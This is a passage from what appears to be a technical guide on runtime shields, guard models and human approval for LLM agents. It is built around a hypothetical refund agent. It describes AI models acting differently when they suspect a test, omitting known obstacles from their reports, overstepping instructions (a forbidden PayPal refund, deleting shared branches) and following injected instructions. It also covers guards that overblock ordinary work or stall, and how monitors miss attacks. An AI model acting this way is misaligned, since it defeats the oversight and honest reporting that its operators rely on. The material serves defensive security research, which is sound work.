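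Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Early tests also found the new model easier to talk out of its restrictions, so OpenAI made its refusals stricter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the stricter limits make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

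### What a good result can miss

A red team tests only the attacks that someone has thought of. AISI says that past incidents helped it assess Astra, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an open problem. Bringing in new attackers each round helps, particularly people who have not seen the existing list of attacks. For irreversible outcomes, limiting what the agent can reach works better than more testing, because the limits also apply to attacks nobody has invented yet.

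Scorers make mistakes, and the dangerous ones are successful attacks they miss. If the shop's checks catch only 80% of real leaks, recording no leaks in 300 attempts rules out leak rates above about 1.25%, instead of the 1% it would with perfect checks. The shop can measure the checks' catch rate by having a tester leak invented customer details by hand in 50 different ways and counting how many of those leaks the checks find.

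A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a harder problem. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Test environments also contain clues that they are tests. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in one of its sandboxes that worked out the organisation's name despite countermeasures.

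A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which makes the result too good, or attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result. Anthropic supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings. The shop can use a cheaper method. During the staged rollout, it can place invented customers and orders among the real ones, with payments that go to its own account, and compare the agent's behaviour there with its behaviour in April. If the two differ, the shop should believe the live result.

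Results also go out of date. A new model can be less resistant than the old one, as GPT-6.2 was in its first tests, and a small change to a tool can matter just as much. If a developer gives `look_up_order` a new field for courier comments, strangers can write in a place that April's clean result doesn't cover. Each result should lapse when the model, the instructions or a tool changes. A shop that rents its model should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed and give notice before replacing it, or the result may lapse without anyone at the shop knowing.

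## Writing rules that check each tool call

When the refund agent starts work in May, a runtime shield will check each call the model makes to its four tools before the call runs. The simplest kind of shield is ordinary code that compares each proposed call with written rules, so a persuasive email has no effect on it. Some rules, such as "pay nothing to a card that wasn't used for the purchase", concern a single call. Others depend on what the agent did earlier or on what could still go wrong later, and researchers worked out how to enforce these rules before language models had tools.

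### From a rule to a game

Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2018. In shield synthesis, a program builds the shield from the rule, so nobody has to foresee every situation in which the rule matters. The shield must stop the agent from ever breaking the rule. It must also interfere as little as possible, because a shield that blocked every call would prevent violations but make the agent useless.

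The construction has four steps:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a set of states that records only as much of the past as the rule needs. For "no refund before the order is verified", three states are enough: unverified, verified and violated.
2. Turn the automaton into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent's moves are actions, and the environment's moves are responses, such as a tool's result or a decision by staff. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a violated state.
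3. Work backwards from the violated states. A position where the environment moves next is lost if *at least one* response leads to a lost position. A position where the agent moves next is lost only if *every* action leads to one. Repeat until no new lost positions turn up.
4. While the agent runs, block any action that leads to a lost position and allow all others.

The third step matters because an action can obey every rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the agent can promise refunds only through a fixed email template, so each promise is a tool call that the shield can check. One rule requires the agent to pay any promised refund the same day. Another forbids paying more than $200 on an order without staff approval. If the agent promises a customer $300 before getting approval, the promise itself breaks neither rule, but the agent will have to break one of them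 if staff refuse. The shield therefore blocks the promise until staff have approved the refund.

### Four calls about a kettle

The rule about verified orders looks like this in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events:

¬refund(x) W verified(x)

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". Order x may not be refunded until it is verified, and if it is never verified, it may never be refunded. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rule for business travel, where an agent must check the distance of a route before booking it. Each route is tracked separately, and the refund agent's orders must be too. Without the x, verifying one order would allow refunds on all of them.

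The shop should define verified(x) by the contents of the order record, not just by the lookup. Here, verified(x) means that `look_up_order` returned a record for x with the customer's email address and a delivery date in the last 30 days. Suppose a customer asks for a $38 refund on order 4417.

| Call | State before the call | Decision | State after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund(order="4417", amount=38)` | 4417 unverified | Block | 4417 unverified |
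| `look_up_order(order="4417")` | 4417 unverified | Allow, and the record matches | 4417 verified |
| `issue_refund(order="4471", amount=38)` | 4471 unverified | Block | 4471 unverified |
| `issue_refund(order="4417", amount=38)` | 4417 verified | Allow | 4417 verified |

In the third call, the agent swaps two digits, and the shield detects the error only because it keeps a separate state for each order.

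The same rule would have allowed a refund of $380 in the last row, since it says nothing about money. The shop needs a limit on the argument as well:

amount ≤ price(x) − refunded(x)

The price comes from the order record, and the amount already refunded comes from the payment log. The $38 refund passes because 38 ≤ 38 − 0. If the payment system pays and then reports a time-out, the agent may try again, but the limit is now 38 − 38 = 0, so the shield blocks the second payment. The simpler rule, amount ≤ price(x), would have allowed it.

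### What the guarantee assumes

If the agent starts in a position that isn't lost and the shield checks every action, the agent never breaks the rule. This is a theorem about the game, so it applies to the shop only if the game models the shop accurately.

Every route to the payment system must pass through the shield. If a script in `run_code` can reach that system directly, it can pay refunds that the shield never checks, and only a sandbox can block that route. The game must also include every possible response. If its designer assumed that a payment either succeeds or fails, the game has no state for a payment that succeeds but reports a time-out.

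A check is reliable only if nothing relevant changes before the action is carried out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption for its own system, requiring that no other process modifies the tools' data. The shop would violate it by running two copies of the refund agent. If a customer wrote twice about order 4417, both copies could find that it had not been refunded, and both could pay. The payment system can prevent this by checking the limit and paying in one indivisible operation.

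The agent must also always have at least one permitted action. Without a permanent option, the shield can end up with nothing safe to allow. Handing the case to staff is a good choice for that option.

### What a rule can refer to

Current designs for language-model agents differ mainly in which facts their rules can use. In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, an agent is about to transfer $100 to Bob. The transfer is the trigger, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider. Developers write the conditions as ordinary Python functions, which can read the whole trajectory. A condition can therefore depend on earlier calls, but developers have to program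 that dependence by hand.

Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, uses rules that require one tool call to come before or after another. The rules can also refer to the arguments of both calls, the results of earlier calls and records the tools hold. These records are essential for checking refunds. In one test, a customer called Mia Garcia returns an order she paid for by credit card, asks for the refund to go to her PayPal account, and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to pay the PayPal account, although its instructions forbade it. Agent-C compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order, even if the agent never looked it up. With that check in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

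Agent-C checks each proposed call with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. It adds the call to the trajectory and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. This is a weaker test than the safety game. Staff *might* approve the $300 refund, so a compliant continuation exists and Agent-C would allow the early promise. If they refuse, the run can end only in an error state, which the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover. For rules that depend only on what has already happened, such as "verify before paying", the two tests give the same result.

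*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts the agent to what its current task needs. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules change during the task. When the refund agent receives an email about order 4417, it might at first be allowed only to look up that order. After the record arrives, the new rules might also allow a refund of up to $38 on it.

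A language model proposes these changes, and letting it approve them too would be dangerous. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to check whether each change allows any call that the old rules didn't. A change that does is an expansion and needs explicit approval, while any other takes effect immediately. An injected gift note might lead the model to propose allowing a script with internet access, but the solver would classify that as an expansion. Progent can be set to refuse all expansions, send them to a person or accept them all, though accepting them all removes the protection.

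CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, bases its rules on where data came from. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan for the task as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the rules.

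For the weekly report, the first model writes its plan before anything reads the gift notes, so a note can't add a step. The labels guard against a subtler attack, where injected text changes the data in a planned step. If a note supplies a new address for the report, the labels show that the address came from a customer and that only staff may read the list, so the interpreter won't send it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a network restriction, which can't stop an agent that has permission to send email from leaking data in a plausible message. It also criticises CaMeL for writing plans in restricted Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

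### Who writes the rules, and what they cost

| Design | What its rules can express | Who writes them | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions on an event, with a choice of responses | Developers, or a model whose rules a person reviews | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Agent-C | Order of calls, arguments, earlier results and tool records | Developers, or a model translating their text | Retail tasks completed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% |
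| Progent | Tools and arguments that the present task may use | A model for each task, with approval of expansions | Maintained on two benchmarks, according to Shi and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Where each value came from and who may read it | Developers write the rules, and a model writes each plan | Good on AgentDojo, but no tasks completed on AgentDyn |

The utility figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs, but they show that a shield doesn't have to make an agent less useful. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of retail tasks without a shield, 37.4% with AgentSpec rules and 53.3% with Agent-C. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task as complete only if the agent also obeyed the rules. The rest may come from Agent-C having the model try again after a bad call. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's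 average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C also complied with the rules in 100% of cases in every test, as the soundness theorem predicts, which mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The attack results are more informative. In 17 retail scenarios with hostile users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful task in five without Agent-C and in none with it. Seventeen scenarios without a failure are by themselves compatible with a true failure rate of about 16%, so the assurance here comes from the proof and the quality of the rules.

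Writing good rules by hand takes work, but one rule can cover many cases. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for 750 scenarios of risky code and 12 for 250 scenarios with a household robot, where a single rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 hazards. The robot completed no hazardous tasks with the rules on. But they wrote these rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk, so the result is evidence that the rules work on known hazards, and only weak evidence about new ones. The rules flagged 333 programs for inspection, and the researchers judged 58 of them (about one in six) to be false alarms.

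Models can write some of these rules. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail rules for Agent-C from plain English, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same compliance and utility with the translated rules as with the hand-written ones. The older OpenAI o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of risky code but prevented only five of eight traffic violations.

Progent needs the least manual work. It also cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. If each of the shop's 200 daily emails led to four changes, that rate would still mean 48 approvals a day. The real number could be higher, because refund cases often require the agent to change its plan and few AgentDojo tasks do.

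*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the further objection that Progent checks tool calls but doesn't address attacks on the agent's text. This applies to some degree to every design here, because a rule can check who receives an email but can't easily check whether what the email says is true.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL has comparable task performance on AgentDojo, but CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn suggests that it suits only tasks that never need a new plan. The shop could reasonably use CaMeL for the weekly report, whose steps are the same every week, and a more flexible design for the inbox.

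### Advice as well as blocking

When a shield blocks a call, the agent often doesn't know what to do instead. MENTOR, the newest of these systems, suggests a permitted call. It also starts from a procedural manual written for people, which most companies already have.

Three language-model agents first turn the manual into rules. A translator writes LTL rules for the order of calls and separate constraints on their arguments. An evaluator reads the same manual, writes test trajectories and labels each one compliant or not. Ordinary code then checks the rules against these labels and returns every disagreement to the translator, which can correct the rule or contest the label. An orchestrator resolves any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this step, on a subscription of $100 a month, and one set of rules covers every later task. They acknowledge that agreement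 between the rules and tests is evidence of a good translation, not proof.

MENTOR then builds the game and marks two kinds of tool at each of the agent's positions. Unsafe tools break a rule at once or make a violation unavoidable. Progressing tools advance an open duty, meaning something the agent still has to do before the task ends. The shop could write such a duty like this:

F(refunded(x) ∨ refused(x) ∨ escalated(x))

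F means "eventually" and ∨ means "or", so every claim must end in a refund, a refusal or a transfer to staff. Under the weak-until rule alone, an agent could comply by looking up the order and doing nothing more. MENTOR blocks the agent from finishing while a duty is open. In the main set of tests, however, the shield stopped doing this after 25 calls, so an agent could still finish with a duty open.

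The advice can reach the agent as text. After the first call about the kettle, a prompt shield would quote the shop's rule about verification and suggest `look_up_order(order="4417")`. After an attempt to refund $380, the solver would look for a permitted amount and suggest the same call with $38. The agent can ignore the suggestion but still can't make the blocked call.

The other method, the token shield, changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Suppose, to simplify, that each tool name is one token, and that the model gives `issue_refund` a probability of 0.7, `look_up_order` 0.2 and `read_email` 0.1. No order has been verified yet, so the shield sets `issue_refund` to 0. It also adds 0.5, the boost used in the experiments, to `look_up_order`, raising it to 0.7. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.875 for `look_up_order` and 0.125 for `read_email`.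 The boost grows each time the agent does something other than look up the order.

The token shield masks a tool's name only if every call to that tool would be unsafe. Once any order is verified, `issue_refund` becomes available again, and the shield has to control the arguments. It checks them one at a time, so an unsafe combination can still get through. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call. The token shield requires access to the model's token probabilities and a separate implementation for each model's call format, so a shop that rents its model will usually have to use the prompt shield.

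### What MENTOR achieved

Anand and colleagues ran each agent on every task five times and report Pass^5, the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. Pass^5 is much stricter than average success, since an agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a Pass^5 of only about 33% (0.8⁵). It suits a refund desk, where customers with the same claim should get the same answer. The table shows results for two commercial models with and without the prompt shield.

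| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47 tasks) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The first two domains are synthetic, and the others adapt a customer-service benchmark. Every score rose, but the standard errors are five to eight percentage points, and most of the gains for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance.

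In the retail tests, Pass^5 alone understates how much the shield helped Haiku. With the shield, the number of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 12 to 23 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 13 to 15 for Haiku. Yet Haiku's success rate in single runs rose from 29% to 41%, nearly as much as GPT-5.4 mini's, which rose from 39% to 53%. Haiku solved more tasks at least once in five attempts, 60% instead of 42%, but it didn't solve them consistently. GPT-5.4 mini solved about as many tasks at least once as it had without the shield, but it solved them much more consistently.

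Small open models sometimes gained far more. On banking tasks from AgentOrca, another benchmark, Llama 3.1-8B succeeded in all five attempts on 0% of tasks without a shield, 43% with the token shield and 76% with the prompt shield. On the Operations tasks, the model did better with the token shield than with the prompt shield (38% against 21%). The size of some gains is uncertain because the paper reports two different baselines. On Operations, Qwen3-8B scored 64% with the prompt shield, but its unshielded score is 45% in the main results and 28% in an appendix.

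The four domains in the table belong to MANTRA, a benchmark by the same four researchers, so the AgentOrca results are a useful outside check. MENTOR didn't perform best in every comparison. In single runs on Operations, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 84% of the time with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR. The AgentSpec rules came from MENTOR's translation process, which suggests much of the benefit comes from the translation.

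Pass^5 here measures whether an agent finishes its task and follows the manual, not whether it resists attack. Anand and colleagues report no tests with injected instructions, so the 77% for GPT-5.4 mini isn't its chance of withstanding a hostile email. They also exclude settings in which the agent has to converse with people, because MENTOR can't check what the agent writes to them. The shop could use MENTOR for lookups and payments, but would need another safeguard against false promises.

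The researchers left another benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scorer doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In a patient registration task, the agent has to look up details such as insurance status and then pass them on. Among the Qwen3 runs that the scorer accepted, 68% of those without a shield contained details that didn't match the lookups, compared with none of those with the prompt shield. A similar scorer would accept a refund agent that verified the order and then paid the wrong amount.

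### Rules that miss the intent

A shield enforces a rule exactly as written. If a shop forbids any single refund above $200 without approval, the agent can still refund $300 in two payments of $150. To prevent this, the rule has to limit the total refunded for each order. Rules written by models can also be too broad or too narrow. When Wang and colleagues asked o1 for a rule against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, it banned all pouring, including pouring water on a houseplant. In another case, its rule protected only the sensitive files named in its examples, not similar ones.

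The quality of the translator has a large effect. The Qwen3 agent completed 64% of Operations tasks in all three attempts with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but 34% with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. Before using generated rules, the shop should run them on old trajectories whose correct outcomes staff already know, including deserved refunds that the rules must allow. The shield can check stored trajectories without running the agent, so disagreements are easy to find.

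Even accurate rules may permit calls that are harmful in combination. Suppose a customer places twelve $38 orders and claims that every item arrived damaged. Each order is verified, each refund is within the price, and the shop loses $456. A rule on refunds per customer would catch this pattern, but only if somebody had thought to write one. Data can also leak through a series of permitted calls. The agent may read an order record, write a customer's address into the weekly report and send the report to a supplier. CaMeL would catch this because its labels stay attached to the address from one call to the next. AgentSpec or Agent-C would need a rule written for that sequence.

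Calls to `run_code` are the hardest to judge, because the argument is a whole program. One AgentSpec condition checks for destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but a program can delete a file in many other ways. Wang and colleagues describe their source code checks as an initial safeguard that data-flow analysis could improve. Rules for the refund agent would be far easier to write if it could run only a short list of approved report scripts with fixed arguments, instead of arbitrary code.

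### Facts that reach the shield through a model

Price and payment method are in the shop's records, so the shield can read them directly, but a fact such as "the lid is cracked" appears only in an email or a photograph. MENTOR handles such facts with a labeler, a language model that turns free text into a fixed set of values. The shield then takes those values as true and applies its rules deterministically, although the labeler's output is not deterministic.

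A shield with a poor labeller can make an agent perform worse than it would with no shield. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the shielded Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. With five open models that had no special training for labelling, the figure fell to between 2% and 7%, well below the same agent's score without a shield. A small Qwen3-4B model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised it to 68%. The choice of labeller made little difference on the retail tasks. Because its effect varies between tasks, a shop has to test the labeller on its own emails.

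The labeler also reads text that an attacker may have written, so an injection that can't manipulate the solver directly may still cause the labeler to report that staff approved a refund. The shop can reduce this risk by never taking approval, identity or amounts from free text. A label should also record who made the claim. In MENTOR's travel example, business class requires an urgent reason, and unshielded agents often invented one after a refusal. The shield accepts a reason only if it was in the user's request. This stops the agent from using an invented reason, but a traveller can still get business class by making one up.

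### Agents that repeat blocked calls

The most common failure that Anand and colleagues saw with other shields was stalling, in which an agent repeats a blocked call until it runs out of steps. In one airline task, the agent had to book an economy flight and reuse the details of an earlier reservation. DynaGuard, a model-based judge, blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly applied a rule about confirming certain changes to every call. Its input also included only the calls that had gone through, so it couldn't detect that it was repeating the same answer.

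Correct rules can also cause an agent to stall. On the business-class task, AgentSpec rightly blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. Those five failures would show up only in a measure of utility, because the agent broke no rule.

Naming a permitted call is the best remedy when the agent is capable enough to use it. Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating blocked calls despite MENTOR's advice, and masking tokens helped where text advice had failed. With a rented model, the shop can instead count blocked calls. After three blocks for the same reason, the program around the agent stops the task and gives staff the email, the blocked calls and the rule. If staff find that the agent was right, they correct the rule and add the case to the regression suite as a call that the shield must allow.

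## Using a guard model or a person to judge actions

Written rules can stop the refund agent from paying $380 for a $38 kettle, but they can't detect whether an email misleads a customer. A truthful email can still harm a customer, for instance by saying that such problems often go away on their own within "a week or two" when she has only five days left to claim.

A rule about what somebody intended is just as hard to write. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. A rule against all deletions would have blocked this command, but it would also have blocked every deletion the user wanted.

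A guard model is a language model or classifier that reads a proposed tool call with some of its context and decides whether the call should run. It can judge situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is sometimes wrong, so it can't offer the guarantees of a rule-based shield.

### What a guard reads and returns

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) divides the work into three parts. A trigger lets a proposed call through, blocks it or sends it to the guard model. The guard model, called the monitor, assesses the risk. A feedback part tells the agent what to do after a block and can also clean up tool results before the agent reads them.

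In the basic version, the monitor reads the user's request, the trajectory so far, the proposed call with its arguments, and a description of the tool. It returns a decision to allow or block, a suspicion score from 0 to 100, a short reason and an instruction for the agent.

In one test, a user asks the agent to upload new files to a code repository. One of the files contains an injected instruction to invite a stranger as a collaborator, and the agent proposes the invitation. Inviting a collaborator is a normal action, so a general rule would probably allow it. The monitor traces the invitation to the file instead of the user and scores it 95, above the blocking threshold of 75. The agent receives a message to skip the invitation and continue the upload, and it finishes the task.

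Liu and colleagues also automate the design of all three parts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, first tries changing each part separately and writes a guide to what helped. It then revises one part per round for up to ten rounds. The version used in the final test is the one with the highest "safe success" on practice cases, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent finishes the user's task and the attack fails.

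The agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every row of this table.

| Guard | AgentDyn: utility | AgentDyn: attacks prevented | AgentDyn: safe success | SHADE-Arena: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.9% | 81.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, called at every step | 13.6% | 100% | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with HARDE | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with HARDE | 93.7% | 98.4% | 93.5% | 50.0% |

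The second row shows the risk of putting a small model in front of every tool. On AgentDyn, Qwen3-8B prevented every attack, but the agent could finish hardly any work. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's short context window and poor judgement of long trajectories. HARDE used the same guard model but relied more on simple checks in the trigger and on better feedback, and utility recovered.

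The tuning procedure may matter less than these figures suggest. A defence that Claude Opus 4.7 designed in a single attempt, without testing, reached 91.2% safe success on AgentDyn with the Qwen guard. HARDE's advantage was larger on SHADE-Arena, where tasks can take over a hundred steps and the agent has a hidden second goal. But SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, and the tuning used three of them.

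On SHADE-Arena, removing HARDE's feedback part reduced safe success from 50.0% to 15.4%, but the agent still avoided the hidden goal in 92.3% of cases. With all three parts removed, it avoided the hidden goal in 91.7% of cases but completed only 8.3% of the main tasks. Additions to the agent's prompt could apparently prevent most of the harm by themselves, and the three parts mainly helped the agent complete its tasks.

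### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a guard model makes most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A proposed call goes through up to four steps:

1. Tools that only read or search run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.
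2. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the guard, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's original description. It gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the guard looks at the same call again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

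The guard reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the guard to approve an action. It also removes tool results, where injections usually arrive. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The guard performed worse when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and tool results. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

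| Test | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised in order to get the job done. The second look removes most false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

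In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. It treated a vague request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as permission. The refund shop can avoid much of this problem with ordinary code that ties each approval to one order and one amount. Approval to refund $300 on order 4417 then can't be used to refund $300 on order 4471.

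Anthropic later gave the guard more facts about the project, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private place. It also created a category of actions that the guard should never approve, even if the user asks for them. The company Apollo Research attacked the guard before and after such changes, and the miss rate on its synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised guard caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

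In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against current Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the guard works, because the average attack success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a company's agents make a million calls and 100 of them are harmful. A guard catches 95% of the harmful calls and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

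If p is the share of calls that are harmful, r the share of harmful calls the guard catches, and f the share of harmless calls it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When harm is this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate f than on the catch rate r. Raising r from 95% to 100% would add only five true alarms. Lowering f from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms from 0.9% to about 9%.

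The refund agent handles 200 emails a day and makes five calls per email, so it takes 1,000 days to make a million calls. The shop would therefore get about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten or eleven days.

Calling the guard only on risky tools reduces the number of alarms, as this invented example shows.

| What the guard checks | Calls checked | Harmful calls among them | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
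|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Refunds, replies and scripts | 400,000 | 100 | 95 | 3,999 | 2.3% |
| Refunds above $50, replies that mention money, and scripts | 50,000 | 80 | 76 | 499 | 13% |

The last row has one false alarm every two days, which is manageable. But 20 harmful calls never reach the guard, so 24 get through instead of five. They might be small wrong refunds, which the shop can tolerate, or replies that reveal another customer's address, which it can't. The shop should choose the trigger first by how much damage a call could do, and then by how many calls the trigger removes from the guard's workload.

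The table also uses a false alarm rate of 1% for every kind of call. If a guard never flags order lookups, nearly all its false alarms come from refunds, replies and scripts, so skipping the lookups would save time and money without removing many alarms. A guard's false alarm rate is therefore worth measuring separately for each tool.

The burden of an alarm depends on whether staff or the agent handles it. If staff spend two minutes on each, 10,094 alarms take about 336 hours. If the agent is told the reason for the alarm and tries something else, as in auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. At auto mode's published rates, and with overeager actions as the harmful calls, the same million calls would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 83 true ones. That would be far too many for staff to review, but workable if the agent handles them by retrying.

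### Treating a person as a guard

A person who approves or refuses calls also misses some harmful ones and stops some harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

Users approved 93% of prompts, so most prompts interrupted them without changing what the agent did. That rate alone can't show that users were careless, because it doesn't measure how many of the approved or refused actions were dangerous. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.99% of prompts. Users also refuse harmless commands, for instance because they would rather do the job another way.

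Anthropic reports a study of 1,053 paid testers that measured their attention by replacing one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The lack of stakes doesn't explain the decline during sessions as easily, because it was the same for early and late prompts.

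The decline makes it risky to send every alarm from a guard to a person. In the first example above, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If the shop's staff became as inattentive as the testers were late in a session, they would stop about five of the 95 harmful calls the guard flagged. It is safer to block a flagged call by default and involve staff only when the agent can't find another way.

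People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. Many of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. The customer with twelve supposedly damaged $38 orders is a good case for this kind of review, because a single approval request listing all twelve would look odd, while twelve separate requests would each look routine.

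A person should still decide when an action is irreversible or expensive and rare enough to get proper attention. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. For the refund agent, staff should approve:

- refunds above $200
- any transfer of customer data outside the company
- any new permission for the agent
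- cases that depend on something only staff know, such as a promise made by phone

The approval screen should take the order, the price and the destination card from the shop's records, because the agent's summary may repeat the error that staff are supposed to catch. If nobody answers, the program should treat that as a refusal. Every week or two, the shop can also plant an obviously wrong refund request for an invented order. If staff approve several of these, they are seeing too many requests or too little information. Sandboxing also reduces the number of requests, and in Claude Code it cut permission prompts by 84%.

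### Revising the defence after a failure

Any guard will miss some harmful actions, and someone then has to decide what to change. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (August 2026), Ruan, Li and colleagues automate this step with a system called HARD. It runs the agent against a set of attacks and collects the trajectories in which the defence failed. A model sorts these failures and writes the changes. If a failure involves a recognisable dangerous command, the model adds a coded rule that blocks calls of that form. If it calls for judgement, the model revises the security guidance in the agent's instructions. The cycle repeats with the updated defence.

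Against fixed attacks, HARD did much better than three hand-built defences. When the attacker had planted false instructions in the agent's stored memory, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time without a defence. HARD reduced this to 13.9% according to the results table or 6.7% according to the text, a large improvement either way.

The results for attacks that spread a harmful goal over several ordinary-looking requests are more informative.

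| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Best hand-built defence | 24.1% |
| HARD, coded rules only | 26.5% |
| HARD, guidance and coded rules | 12.1% |
| HARD, guidance only | 4.8% |

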